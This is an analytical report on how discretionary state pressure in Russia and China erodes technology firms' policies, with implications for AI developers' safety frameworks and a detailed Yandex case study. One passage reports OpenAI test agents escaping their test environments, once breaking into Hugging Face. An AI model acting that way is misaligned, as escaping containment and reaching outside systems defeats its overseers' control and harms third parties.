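# State pressure on technology firms in Russia and China, and what it implies for AI safety commitments

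## Company policies, AI safety commitments and discretionary state power

Technology companies publish policies on what users may post, who may see users' data and, in the case of AI developers, which dangers they test for before releasing a model. Governments sometimes want a company to set such a policy aside. In one country, an agency sends the company a written order citing a statute, and the company challenges it in court, where a judge may strike it down. In another, an official telephones an executive and says what the authorities want. The executive has no written order to appeal and has to guess what would happen if the company refused.

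The telephone call is an example of discretionary pressure, in which officials choose the target, timing and size of a demand or penalty with little effective check from courts or published rules. The opposite is the rule of law, under which published rules bind the state and independent courts can overturn what it does to a firm. Every country falls somewhere between the two. Russia and China have statutes, regulators and courts, and much of the pressure on firms there involves formal paperwork, but both countries are near the discretionary end because a firm cannot count on a judge to stop an official who stretches a rule or applies it to one company and not to its rival. In the United States, courts still decide such disputes, but government pressure on AI companies grew in 2025 and 2026. A country's position can also vary by subject, since judges who would readily review a fine may defer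 to the executive on national security.

Some firms give in to the state before any official has issued an order, to avoid a penalty. This anticipatory compliance often leaves no documents, so outsiders tend to undercount it.

### Four kinds of promise

AI developers make roughly four kinds of promises: safety frameworks, use restrictions, disclosure and outside testing, and internal governance. Each kind restrains different parties, so different parties might want it broken.

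A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing these in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes how the frameworks usually work. The developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability in advance and runs tests meant to draw out everything a model can do. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer tightens security around the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), restricts access, or pauses development or release. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models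 that act on their own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, the promise also covers development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a model counts as Critical for cyber capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and run novel attacks on hard targets when given only a high-level goal.

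OpenAI had to apply that rule in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI isolated its test environments, reduced the model's access to networks and tools, and halted Astra work that did not meet the new controls. Later that month it told reporters that it had paused one type of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that type, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After further tests, the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports delays to parts of both development and release.

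A use restriction is a term by which a developer forbids customers, including governments, from using its model for certain purposes. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute over those limits reached the courts in 2026. A government customer that wants such a restriction removed may also have the power to punish the company for keeping it. A safety framework, by contrast, mostly restrains the developer itself, so a government may have little reason to object to it.

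Disclosure and outside testing let outsiders check a company's work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers one model's safeguards and risk assessments, with separate sections on independent external testing, including tests for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such promises depend on the company giving testers access in time. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

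A company's internal governance determines who makes the decision and who can object. In April 2026 Anthropic amended its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to give more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. OpenAI gives management more control. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In the Astra case, therefore, everyone who judged the danger or the remedy worked for OpenAI or sat on its board, although the company promised to bring in government agencies and safety groups to help with testing.

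### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The closest thing to a common text for these promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Four more joined later. As AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, shows, each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and made eight commitments:

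- to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close its models come to them;
- to explain how it will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights;
- to set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below it;
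- to keep investing in its ability to do all this;
- to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company;
- to be open with the public about how it carries out these commitments, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit;
- to explain how outsiders, governments included, take part in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

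The fourth commitment is by far the strongest. A company that took it literally would withhold a finished model while its competitors sold theirs. But the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the mitigations are good enough. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and give reasons.

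The commitments are expressly voluntary and legally unenforceable, with no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. Signatories have a middling record on the easiest part, publishing a document. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published none, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also Mistral of France and Inflection AI of the United States, so Chinese politics can hardly be the whole explanation.

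Legislators have since turned parts of these promises into legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that sets out how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires and for which the company is still accountable only to itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers "failing" on four of its six dimensions and "strained" on the other two, partly because companies revise them unilaterally, though it credits the companies with a real capacity to correct themselves.

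A promise that the law doesn't enforce is still a credible commitment if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Breaking the promise can drive away customers and staff and embarrass the company publicly, but a government that punishes at will can make keeping it even worse.

The Seoul text also gives a role, little noticed in 2024, to each company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should take that government's input on thresholds "as appropriate", and should share with it, or with other trusted actors, details too sensitive to make public. This looks like a modest form of oversight in a country with independent courts, but where a government can punish a company at will, the government advising on the thresholds is also the party best able to make the company change them.

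### What can become of a policy

A policy survives pressure if it still governs what the firm does afterwards. A text that stays on the company's website while staff ignore it has not survived. When a government leans on a firm, the policy can meet one of four ends:

- the firm keeps the policy in practice, at some cost to itself;
- the firm keeps it on paper only;
- the firm rewrites it;
- the policy ends because the company changes owner or leaves the market, as Google did in 2010 when it stopped running a censored search engine in mainland China.

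Commercial pressure produces the same outcomes, and there are already examples at AI companies. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a fair example of a company following its policy, since it slowed down when its framework called for it. However, Constantin reports that in the three weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times, once breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. No government was asking the company to drop its rules, so the episode is evidence that a company can follow its framework despite the pressure of a release schedule, but little evidence of whether it would do so under pressure from a state.

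Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research group on AI governance, Anthropic reasoned that some of the old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, and that a developer that kept them when others did not might fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. The company did not lower any mitigation already in place. Its reasoning involves no threat from officials. A rewritten policy alone is therefore not a sign of state pressure, and attributing the change to a government requires evidence of what it demanded and when.

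Companies also revise these policies routinely. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Version 3.0 removed a promise, and version 3.2, two months later, gave the trust its new powers over outside review. A revision matters here if it removed the specific term that someone was pressing the company to abandon.

Paper-only compliance is the hardest outcome to detect, because many of the promises are too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among the twelve would score 54%. The assessment found that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Bengio and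 colleagues cite a separate study in which companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary pledges unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. A firm with a vague policy can give in to pressure without changing the policy's text.

### Platform cases as evidence about AI firms

AI safety frameworks are about three years old, and few have been tested by a hostile government. Social networks, search engines and online marketplaces have dealt with the Russian and Chinese states for much longer, and most of the evidence on how discretionary pressure affects a company's policies comes from their experience.

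Singh and Reuel (2025) point out in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that AI developers often run social media platforms as well. Google and Meta do both, and in China Tencent and Alibaba build leading models alongside their older businesses. Singh and Reuel list restrictions on content and data, lawsuits, compulsory audits, rules that keep data inside the country, antitrust cases and heavy fines as means of pressure. Nearly all of these work as well against a model developer as against a social network. They add that a state can cut a company off from electricity, cloud services or computing power. This hurts AI developers more, because they cannot train their next model without these resources.

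Platform cases should be a better guide to use restrictions and promises about handing over information than to the testing rules in a safety framework. Platform policies usually concerned speech and personal data, and states had a clear motive to break them because officials wanted posts removed or users identified. A promise to test whether a model can help with biological weapons does not hinder censors.

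An autocracy may also want some safety promises kept. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments that resembles the Seoul text. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces the Chinese commitments to a think tank and an industry alliance that both answer to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and argues that the ministry's backing gives them particular weight. Earlier pledges from the same alliance became the basis of Chinese regulation on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese developer might therefore keep a safety promise more faithfully than an American developer with no ministry behind it, for as long as the ministry cares. But the ministry does not care equally about every promise. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines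 and on what a company will do when a model crosses one, while the Chinese text gives more space to data and infrastructure security. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive because it was anxious to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

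## Why promises weaken when the state can punish at will

Governments also promise companies, often only by implication, that a licence will last its full term, that a tax will follow the published rate, and that a refusal to hand over data will lead to a hearing rather than a raid. A company that cannot rely on such promises will struggle to keep its own promises to users. Economists have studied government promises mostly through loans to kings, because the records show what the king owed and paid.

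### Rulers who cannot bind themselves

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) compares English public finance before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II and took control of taxation. In 1617 James I had borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8%, and repaid the principal only in 1628. The courts offered lenders little protection because the king paid the judges and could dismiss them. The Crown openly fired two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against it.

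A ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them, or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. A king has some reason to protect his record, since defaulting makes it harder to borrow again, but only if he cares about future loans. In a war that may cost him the throne, money now is worth more to him than future credit, and North and Weingast point to a long history of wartime default.

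After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders were offering far more money at much lower interest rates, which is hard to explain unless they thought the government had become less likely to cheat them.

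Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made the same point about ordinary companies. The "right" to be sued helps a corporation, though it looks like a burden, because without it nobody would lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it. Likewise, a government's promises are hard to believe when it is too powerful for any court to hold it to its word.

Where courts can't enforce a promise, the parties can sometimes enforce it themselves by handing over something they would hate to lose. Rulers once exchanged hostages for this purpose. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business and distinguished commitments, in which both sides act to protect a relationship, from threats, by which one side tries to seize an advantage. Both arise mainly where someone has made a specialised investment that cannot be reversed. A data centre is a good example, because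 the company that built it cannot take it away. When the state can punish at will, it can act against the company's buildings, licences and staff, while the company seldom holds anything that the state would miss as much. The investment therefore lets the state threaten the company without giving the company any assurance that the state will keep its own promises.

A state with unchecked power may still have plenty of working law. Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until 1938, described this combination in Nazi Germany in *The Dual State* (1941), the first version of which he wrote there in secret. In what he called the "normative state", courts and agencies applied statutes and protected contracts and private property. In the "prerogative state", the authorities acted without legal limit. Ordinary law governed a matter until the authorities declared it political,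 and no court could overrule that declaration. Fraenkel called this power "jurisdiction over jurisdiction". In November 1938, for example, an administrative court in Saxony held that officials could refuse a building permit under the emergency decree of February 1933 without giving reasons. The court insisted that normal procedure still applied wherever officials did not invoke the decree.

Fraenkel confined his argument to Germany and declined to judge dictatorships he did not know at first hand. Russia and China today obviously differ from Nazi Germany, but his distinction is still useful because it explains how a company could win a contract dispute in March and find in June that no judge will hear its complaint about a police raid. The boundary also moves, and *Fraenkel's Dual State*, a history of labour law under the Nazis, traces how it shifted during the dictatorship. A company that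 has done well in commercial cases therefore knows little about its chances once officials call something a matter of security.

### A simple model

One inequality captures most of this argument. A company under pressure keeps a policy if

B ≥ p × L × (1 − c × r)

where

- B is what keeping the policy is worth to the company, in customers, staff, reputation and anything else it values;
- p is the chance that the state punishes the company for keeping it;
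- L is the size of the loss if the state does;
- c is the chance that a court overturns the punishment;
- r is the share of the loss that the company then recovers.

The right-hand side is the company's expected loss. Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100, p is 0.3 and L is 1,000. Without courts, the expected loss is 300, which is more than B, so the company gives way. If a court overturns the punishment 60% of the time and the company then recovers 80% of its loss, the expected loss falls to 52% of 300, or 156, and the company still gives way. It holds out only with the strongest courts in the table.

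| Courts | c | r | Expected loss | What the company does | It gives way if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 300 | Gives way | 10% |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 156 | Gives way | 19% |
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.95 | 72 | Keeps the policy | 42% |

Winning in court helps little if the victory comes late, because customers who leave during two years of litigation may not come back. With these numbers, a company certain to win but able to recover only 60% of its loss would still face an expected loss of 120, and would give way. A judge who suspends the punishment while the case continues raises r, so early orders matter as much as final verdicts in disputes such as Anthropic's with the US government in 2026. In a dual state, c may be close to zero in the cases that officials care about most.

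A policy can look solid for years and then collapse. With moderate courts, the company in the example would keep its policy if the chance of punishment doubled from 9% to 18%, but would drop it at 20%. Klein makes a similar point about business contracts in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*. Courts and the parties' own sanctions together create a range of conditions in which both sides honour the deal, and a large enough change in the market pushes them outside that range.

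States can influence every term except perhaps r, which depends mostly on the courts. A change of owner can lower B, since the new owners may not value the policy or may owe their position to officials who dislike it. A group of Russian buyers acquired Yandex, Russia's largest search company, in 2024.

When the state threatens an individual, that person bears L. An executive who owns 1% of the company has a stake of 1 in a policy worth 100, but would serve the whole of any prison sentence. No court can give back two years in detention, so r is close to zero however good the lawyers are. The company may therefore have good reason to refuse the state's demand even when the person who must sign the refusal does not.

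Regulators can raise L by choosing when to act. Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, in November 2020, two days before trading was to begin.

Vague rules prevent a company from knowing p, the chance that it will be punished. A company knows which conduct is safe when a rule is clear, but under a vague rule it might think the chance of punishment is either 5% or 55% and be unable to find out which. A cautious manager will plan for 55%. Schelling argued that vagueness normally weakens a threat, because the person threatened expects the other side to use any loophole to avoid carrying it out. But he meant punishments that hurt both parties. Fining a small company does the state almost no harm, so officials can be vague. They have to be more careful with a company whose collapse would damage the economy.

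The inequality leaves out what happens afterwards. As Schelling observes, a concession also changes the other side's estimate of how firm you are, so a company that gives way may soon face a larger demand. That gives the company a reason to hold out, which raises B. Officials reason the same way, and may punish one company even when the harm to the state outweighs the gain from that case alone, because other companies are watching.

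### Giving way before anyone asks

A company can estimate all five quantities before any official contacts it. If the expected loss is greater than B, its best option may be to drop the policy quietly, before an official has made a public demand and would lose face by retreating. Anticipatory compliance arises this way, and it can happen without any hint from officials, as long as the company believes that p is high.

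The model also explains why visible punishments can be rare in a country where companies strongly fear punishment. In the model, p is the chance that the state punishes a company that holds out, not the share of all companies it punishes. For example, 100 companies in a country without effective courts might all face a p of 0.3 but value the policy differently, with values spread evenly from 0 to 400. If L, the loss from punishment, is 800, the expected loss is 240, so 60 companies drop the policy, 40 keep it and the state punishes 12. If L rises to 1,200, the expected loss is 360, so 90 companies drop the policy, ten keep it and the state punishes three, a quarter as many as before.

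As Schelling described, a threat works when the other side believes it, and then there is no need to carry it out. States still have reason to punish someone occasionally, because companies will stop believing a threat they never see carried out.

Officials can produce a similar effect without threatening anyone in particular. In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* (2026), Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues that the July 2025 US executive order against "woke AI" made basic ethical protections politically risky by attaching a hostile label to them, even though it did not change what companies could do with their products. Competition adds to the pressure. A developer that keeps its safeguards may lose government contracts to one that drops them, so each has a reason to drop them whatever the others do.

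Gregory cites Palantir, a data analytics firm, as an example of a company that moved first. This is weak evidence of anticipatory compliance, because Palantir built its business on surveillance and military work and may simply have agreed with the government. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is acting out of agreement or fear.

### Why a ruler might hold back

A state that can punish at will still has reason to hold back, because ruining every company it disliked would leave it with too few. North and Weingast accept that a ruler can often collect more revenue by giving subjects some security, and they cite work by the historian John Veitch showing that medieval states mostly honoured their debts. Even in Nazi Germany, Werner Best, the legal counsel of the Gestapo, wrote that many state activities should follow rules so that people could predict them. Fraenkel noted that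 the regime generally counted business leaders among the "constructive forces" that ordinary law protected. An AI developer that officials regard as a national asset might likewise keep a policy that a less favoured company could not.

This kind of protection lasts while the ruler needs what the company supplies. Veitch found that the major defaults came when rulers gained a second, usually more plentiful, source of money. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began operating there on a larger scale. A technology company could similarly lose its protection once a more obedient rival can do its work.

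A ruling party may also partly constrain its leader. Hough and Grier, in *England*, fault North and Weingast for ignoring the causes of the revolution of 1688. They draw on North's later work, which describes elite coalitions, including the military, that keep order by excluding everyone else from politics and dividing monopoly profits among themselves. A leader who depends on such a coalition has reason to keep his bargains with its members, so a company with powerful backers may find its assets fairly safe. But these bargains are with insiders and mostly about money, so they would protect a privacy or safety policy only if someone in the coalition wanted to keep it.

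Singh and Reuel note that companies can push back against the state by refusing orders, threatening to relocate or using their economic weight. The technology industry contributed 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, for example, which gives officials there a reason to listen. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* (2025) that technology companies in both the United States and China have become co-regulators of AI, often by exploiting differences between local jurisdictions, and concludes that "democracy versus autocracy" is too crude a description of the two systems. Companies can also act together. Medieval rulers encouraged merchants to form guilds because a guild could withdraw its trade if a ruler cheated its members, which made the ruler's promises more believable.

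Schelling's theory also suggests that people can protect themselves from extortion by being visibly unable to do what the extortionist demands. The secret ballot protects voters this way because nobody can check how they voted. A company could try to do the same by giving up the technical ability to comply.

All this helps more with some demands than with others. Companies that help write AI rules can trade one provision for another, but they have little to trade when the security services want a particular user's messages. Relocation is also a weak threat for a company whose staff and equipment are already in the country.

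### Telling restraint from fear

If a government rarely punishes companies, it may be restraining itself, or the companies may be too frightened to give it cause. Counting punishments cannot settle the question. Other evidence is more useful:

- **What happens in a crisis.** Restraint that depends on the ruler's convenience should fail during a war or mass protests, even if the law stays the same. Policies that hold through a crisis suggest a stronger constraint.
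- **Differences in exposure.** Two companies may have the same policy, but only one has staff and assets within the state's reach. If that one alone drops the policy, fear is a likely explanation.
- **What happens after the pressure ends.** A company that restores a policy once its people are safe probably never stopped believing in it.
- **Court rulings on political matters.** Judges have to stop officials in cases that the officials regard as important.
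- **Prices.** North and Weingast used interest rates because lenders were staking their own money on the government's word. Investors who accept only a low price for shares in exposed companies may be expressing a similar judgement, though many other things affect share prices.

The choice of cases can mislead even a careful researcher. In the earlier example of 100 companies, with L at 800, 60 drop the policy quietly, 28 keep it and go unpunished, and 12 keep it and are punished. So 60% of the companies give way, and 70% of those that hold out escape punishment. But journalists will mostly write about the 12 that are punished, and their readers might wrongly conclude that companies usually resist and that resistance usually ends badly.

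Case selection can also make companies look weaker than they are, because a researcher who starts with policies that collapsed will miss the company that refused a demand in private and heard nothing more. The theory has a similar weakness, since North and Weingast set out to explain an English success they already knew about. They acknowledge that their account contains "Whig" history, which follows the concerns of the winning side.

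A better method is to choose the companies before looking at what they did, for example all twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments or every company that received a particular order. Such lists are hard to compile for Russia and China, where many demands never become public. Most of the known cases involve companies that fought, left or were visibly punished, so they are better evidence of how pressure works than of how often it succeeds.

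## Changing who owns and controls the company

A government can pressure the people who run a company or arrange for others to replace them. The prospect of a new owner often influences managers long before any shares change hands, because they will make large concessions to keep the company. Yandex, the Russian search company, delayed a change of owner for sixteen years through a series of bargains with the Kremlin. The case is unusually well documented because former employees later described many of these bargains to journalists.

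### Yandex and the golden share

Arkady Volozh and Ilya Segalovich launched Yandex in 1997 and added Yandex.News in 2004. Yandex.News gathered stories from a wide range of outlets, grouped them by topic and put the top five headlines on the homepage, just above the search box. Daucé and Loveluck (2021), in *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation*, quote a Yandex executive's estimate that about 20 million people a day saw those headlines in 2017. The company maintained that an algorithm picked them without human involvement, based on how often other outlets cited a story and how recent and informative it was. Officials wanted Yandex to give up its policy of leaving the selection to an algorithm.

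Kremlin officials first sought control over the news on Yandex's homepage in 2008, soon after Russia's war with Georgia. Reiter (2022), in *'Toxic assets' How Russia's invasion of Ukraine tore Yandex apart*, recounts a meeting between Lev Gershenzon, then head of Yandex.News, and Vladislav Surkov, the first deputy head of the presidential administration. The officials wanted the homepage to carry only articles from sources the Kremlin approved, and they wanted access to the page's controls "in the event of war". Yandex's managers talked them out of both demands, and the company kept its news sources for about eight more years.

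Yandex had to concede something on ownership much sooner. It was preparing to list its shares in the United States, and officials complained to the founders that its shareholders were Western. Mironenko's history of the company, *Yandex*, describes how the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, who was on good terms with the Kremlin, tried to buy a large stake that summer. Yandex turned him down, but it still needed a way to reassure the state.

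In September 2009 Yandex sold a golden share, a tiny holding with special rights, to the state-controlled bank Sberbank for €1. This let Sberbank veto any purchase that would give one investor, or a group of related investors, more than 25% of the company. Yandex (2009) stressed that the share carried no board seat and no influence over operating decisions. The company hoped to save its listing and keep its founders in charge, and it achieved both. It listed on Nasdaq in May 2011, and the arrangement lasted ten years. The veto was also of some use to the founders, since it could stop a buyer like Usmanov. But Marin (2023), in *How the Kremlin Subjugated Yandex*, considers the sale the moment when Yandex first came to depend on the Kremlin.

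Yandex's 2011 prospectus warned investors that others might see a political agenda in its news service, "which could subject us to politically motivated actions", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Warns of Oligarch Takeover* (2011). One analyst dismissed the warning, saying a company could list even aliens as a risk. But Mail.ru Group, a Russian rival that had gone public a few months earlier, had mentioned neither state interference nor a takeover by oligarchs in its own prospectus.

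Yandex also benefited from the state. Russia's antitrust agency took up its complaint that Google was forcing its own search engine on Android phones, and in 2017 Google agreed to offer Russian users a choice. *The limits of compromise* (Dergacheva, 2022) describes how Yandex later announced that every computer, tablet and phone sold in Russia would come with its software from January 2022, a requirement that only the government could enforce. Favours like these give a company more to lose if it refuses the state's demands.

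### A neutral algorithm and an approved list

Officials turned their attention to Yandex's news service again after the mass protests over election fraud in 2011 and 2012 and the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In 2015 Timur Prokopenko, from the presidential administration's domestic policy department, revived the idea of a list of sources. A Yandex employee who helped compile it told Reiter that the officials wanted three to five outlets and settled for 15. Yandex's staff chose them from the 50 that other media cited most, and included some low-ranking ones only because the administration liked them. Prokopenko also asked for an "access button" to the homepage. The managers again refused to provide one, but agreed to use the list if necessary.

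A 2016 law made large news aggregators liable for the stories they displayed, unless the outlet was registered with Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator. When the law took effect in January 2017, the BBC's Russian service and Meduza, a Russian news site based in Latvia, disappeared from Yandex's homepage. According to former employees, Yandex also introduced a list of 15 permitted outlets, which left out Novaya Gazeta and Ekho Moskvy, two critical outlets that were registered. Yandex managed to keep RBK, a business news outlet that officials considered disloyal.

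Volozh had told a journalist that he would close the news service if the law passed. Parliament softened the bill, and he kept the service open. By giving way, Yandex protected its other businesses and kept Yandex.News for about five more years. Tatyana Isaeva, who had run the service since 2012, resigned. She saw no point in an aggregator if every outlet presented events the same way.

Daucé and Loveluck tested what remained of the neutrality claim. They had no access to the algorithm, so they compared its sources with its headlines. Yandex's public database listed 7,107 sources in December 2019. During June 2020 the researchers recorded the homepage headlines every two hours, and the roughly 3,000 they collected came from only 14 outlets. They continued until December and found the same 14. State-owned outlets supplied somewhat under 40% of the June headlines. Most of the other outlets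 had private owners loyal to the authorities, and several had replaced their editorial teams under pressure.

Large outlets dominate other aggregators too, though less completely than on the Yandex homepage, where they supplied all the links. In an American study that Daucé and Loveluck use for comparison, 20 sources supplied over half the links in Google's "Top Stories" box, and more than 650 others supplied the rest.

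The law explains part of this result, but not why Novaya Gazeta and Ekho Moskvy never appeared. An algorithm that rewards citations would also favour big outlets, even without pressure from the Kremlin. Ten of the 14 outlets were also among the 14 that Russian media cited most that month. Daucé and Loveluck therefore did not claim to have demonstrated outright censorship.

Reiter's sources supplied much of the missing evidence a year later. They named 13 of the 15 outlets on the approved list, and 11 of those 13 are among the 14 in the audit. Marin says a leak of the news service's source code confirmed that a list existed. When Reiter asked Yandex about the list, the company said an algorithm chose the top stories automatically from registered outlets.

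That reply may have been accurate but incomplete. An algorithm can rank stories without interference while officials influence which outlets it is allowed to rank. The neutrality policy still existed but no longer kept the results neutral, and someone who checked the ranking formula for political bias might have found nothing wrong with it. An AI developer could undermine a safety framework in a similar way, by running every test the framework describes while letting someone else decide which models to test.

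### The foundation, the war and the sale

Sberbank was building its own technology business and eventually wanted more of Yandex than a veto. In October 2018 it offered to buy up to 30% of the company. According to two of Mironenko's sources, it presented the purchase as protection against influential people who were interested in Yandex. The following year a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of major internet companies to 20%. bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share* reports that the proposed limit later rose to 49%, which Yandex could have met without any change, but the debate had already alarmed investors.

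Yandex negotiated a settlement with the Kremlin in November 2019. It created a Public Interest Foundation, with a board of 11 Russian citizens, to hold the golden share, according to *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*. The foundation could stop any investor from acquiring more than 10% of the votes, a threshold lowered from 25%. It could also nominate two directors and veto transfers of important intellectual property or Russian users' data to foreigners. Kravets-Meinke (2024) adds in *The Sad Fate of Yandex* that the government could use the foundation to replace the management temporarily in the national interest.

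In return, the bill was dropped, Yandex kept its foreign investors and Volozh kept control. That same month, Stanovaya (2019) warned in *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile* that the company was still vulnerable. The settlement lasted 27 months, until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Meanwhile Yandex was giving way in its other services. Kravets-Meinke lists several cases:

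- In 2017 it disabled an electronic wallet through which the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was raising money for his presidential campaign.
- In 2019 it confirmed that it had shared encryption keys for user data with the intelligence service.
- In 2021 it removed the website of Navalny's tactical voting campaign from its search results when the authorities demanded it.

On the fourth day of the invasion, Tonya Samsonova, who ran Yandex's question-and-answer service from Brussels, found out that her father in Moscow didn't know Russian troops were bombing Ukraine. She blamed the Yandex homepage's headlines and asked a colleague with control over them to change them. He asked her to stop calling, because such conversations were dangerous for him.

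Other employees asked management to take the news off the homepage. Elena Bunina, the chief executive, answered that removing it would bring ten minutes of glory, after which everything would be as before, "only Yandex will be gone". Managers told Reiter they feared nationalisation, and a source close to the presidential administration confirmed it was possible. Meanwhile, daily visitors to Yandex.News rose from 8.9 million in January to 14 million in March.

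DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) reports that people searching Yandex from Russia also could not find links to the BBC, Meduza or Radio Free Europe. The Moscow Times' *Russian Search Engines Remove Independent Media, 'Extremist' Instagram Results* (2022) reports that in April 2022 Yandex and VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, said they had stopped showing certain results to comply with Russian law.

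In the most famous example, early that month, Yandex image searches for Bucha, a Ukrainian town where Russian troops had killed civilians, returned only pictures of tourist sights, while Google showed the atrocities. Kravets-Meinke regards this as political bias. Yandex replied that its image search gives recent pictures low priority when people look up a place name, and a long-serving employee told Reiter that image search couldn't keep up with the news. The image results could have a political or a technical cause, but the missing news sites leave little doubt about political bias.

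Yandex then tried to save its search, taxi and delivery businesses by getting rid of its news service. On 28 April 2022 it announced the sale of Yandex.News and Zen, a blogging and recommendation service, to VK, the parent company of VKontakte. Vladimir Kiriyenko ran VK. His father, Sergey Kiriyenko, oversaw the news on Yandex from the presidential administration, according to sources on both sides. The Bell's *How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management* cites a source close to the company who said that Yandex's continued existence depended on the sale. Yandex said that talks had begun in late 2021, before the war. VK also got Yandex's main web address, yandex.ru. The old owners kept the rest of the company for less than two years.

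Volozh resigned in June 2022, after the European Union imposed sanctions on him, and stayed in Israel. Andrei Kostin, the head of the state bank VTB, suggested putting Yandex under external management, which would have amounted to nationalisation. Marin reports that the idea won little support because it might have led the engineers to leave. The engineers' ability to leave gave Yandex some protection from seizure but did not protect it from a forced sale. In August 2023 Volozh called the invasion "barbaric". By October, press reports put his expected payment at $70–80 million instead of $250 million.

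In February 2024 Yandex announced that its Dutch parent would sell all the Russian businesses for 475 billion roubles (Yandex, 2024). The Russian authorities require foreign owners who leave to sell at a discount of at least 50% (Interfax, *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles*). The parent's market value had averaged 918 billion roubles over the previous three months, and the businesses being sold brought in more than 95% of its revenue.

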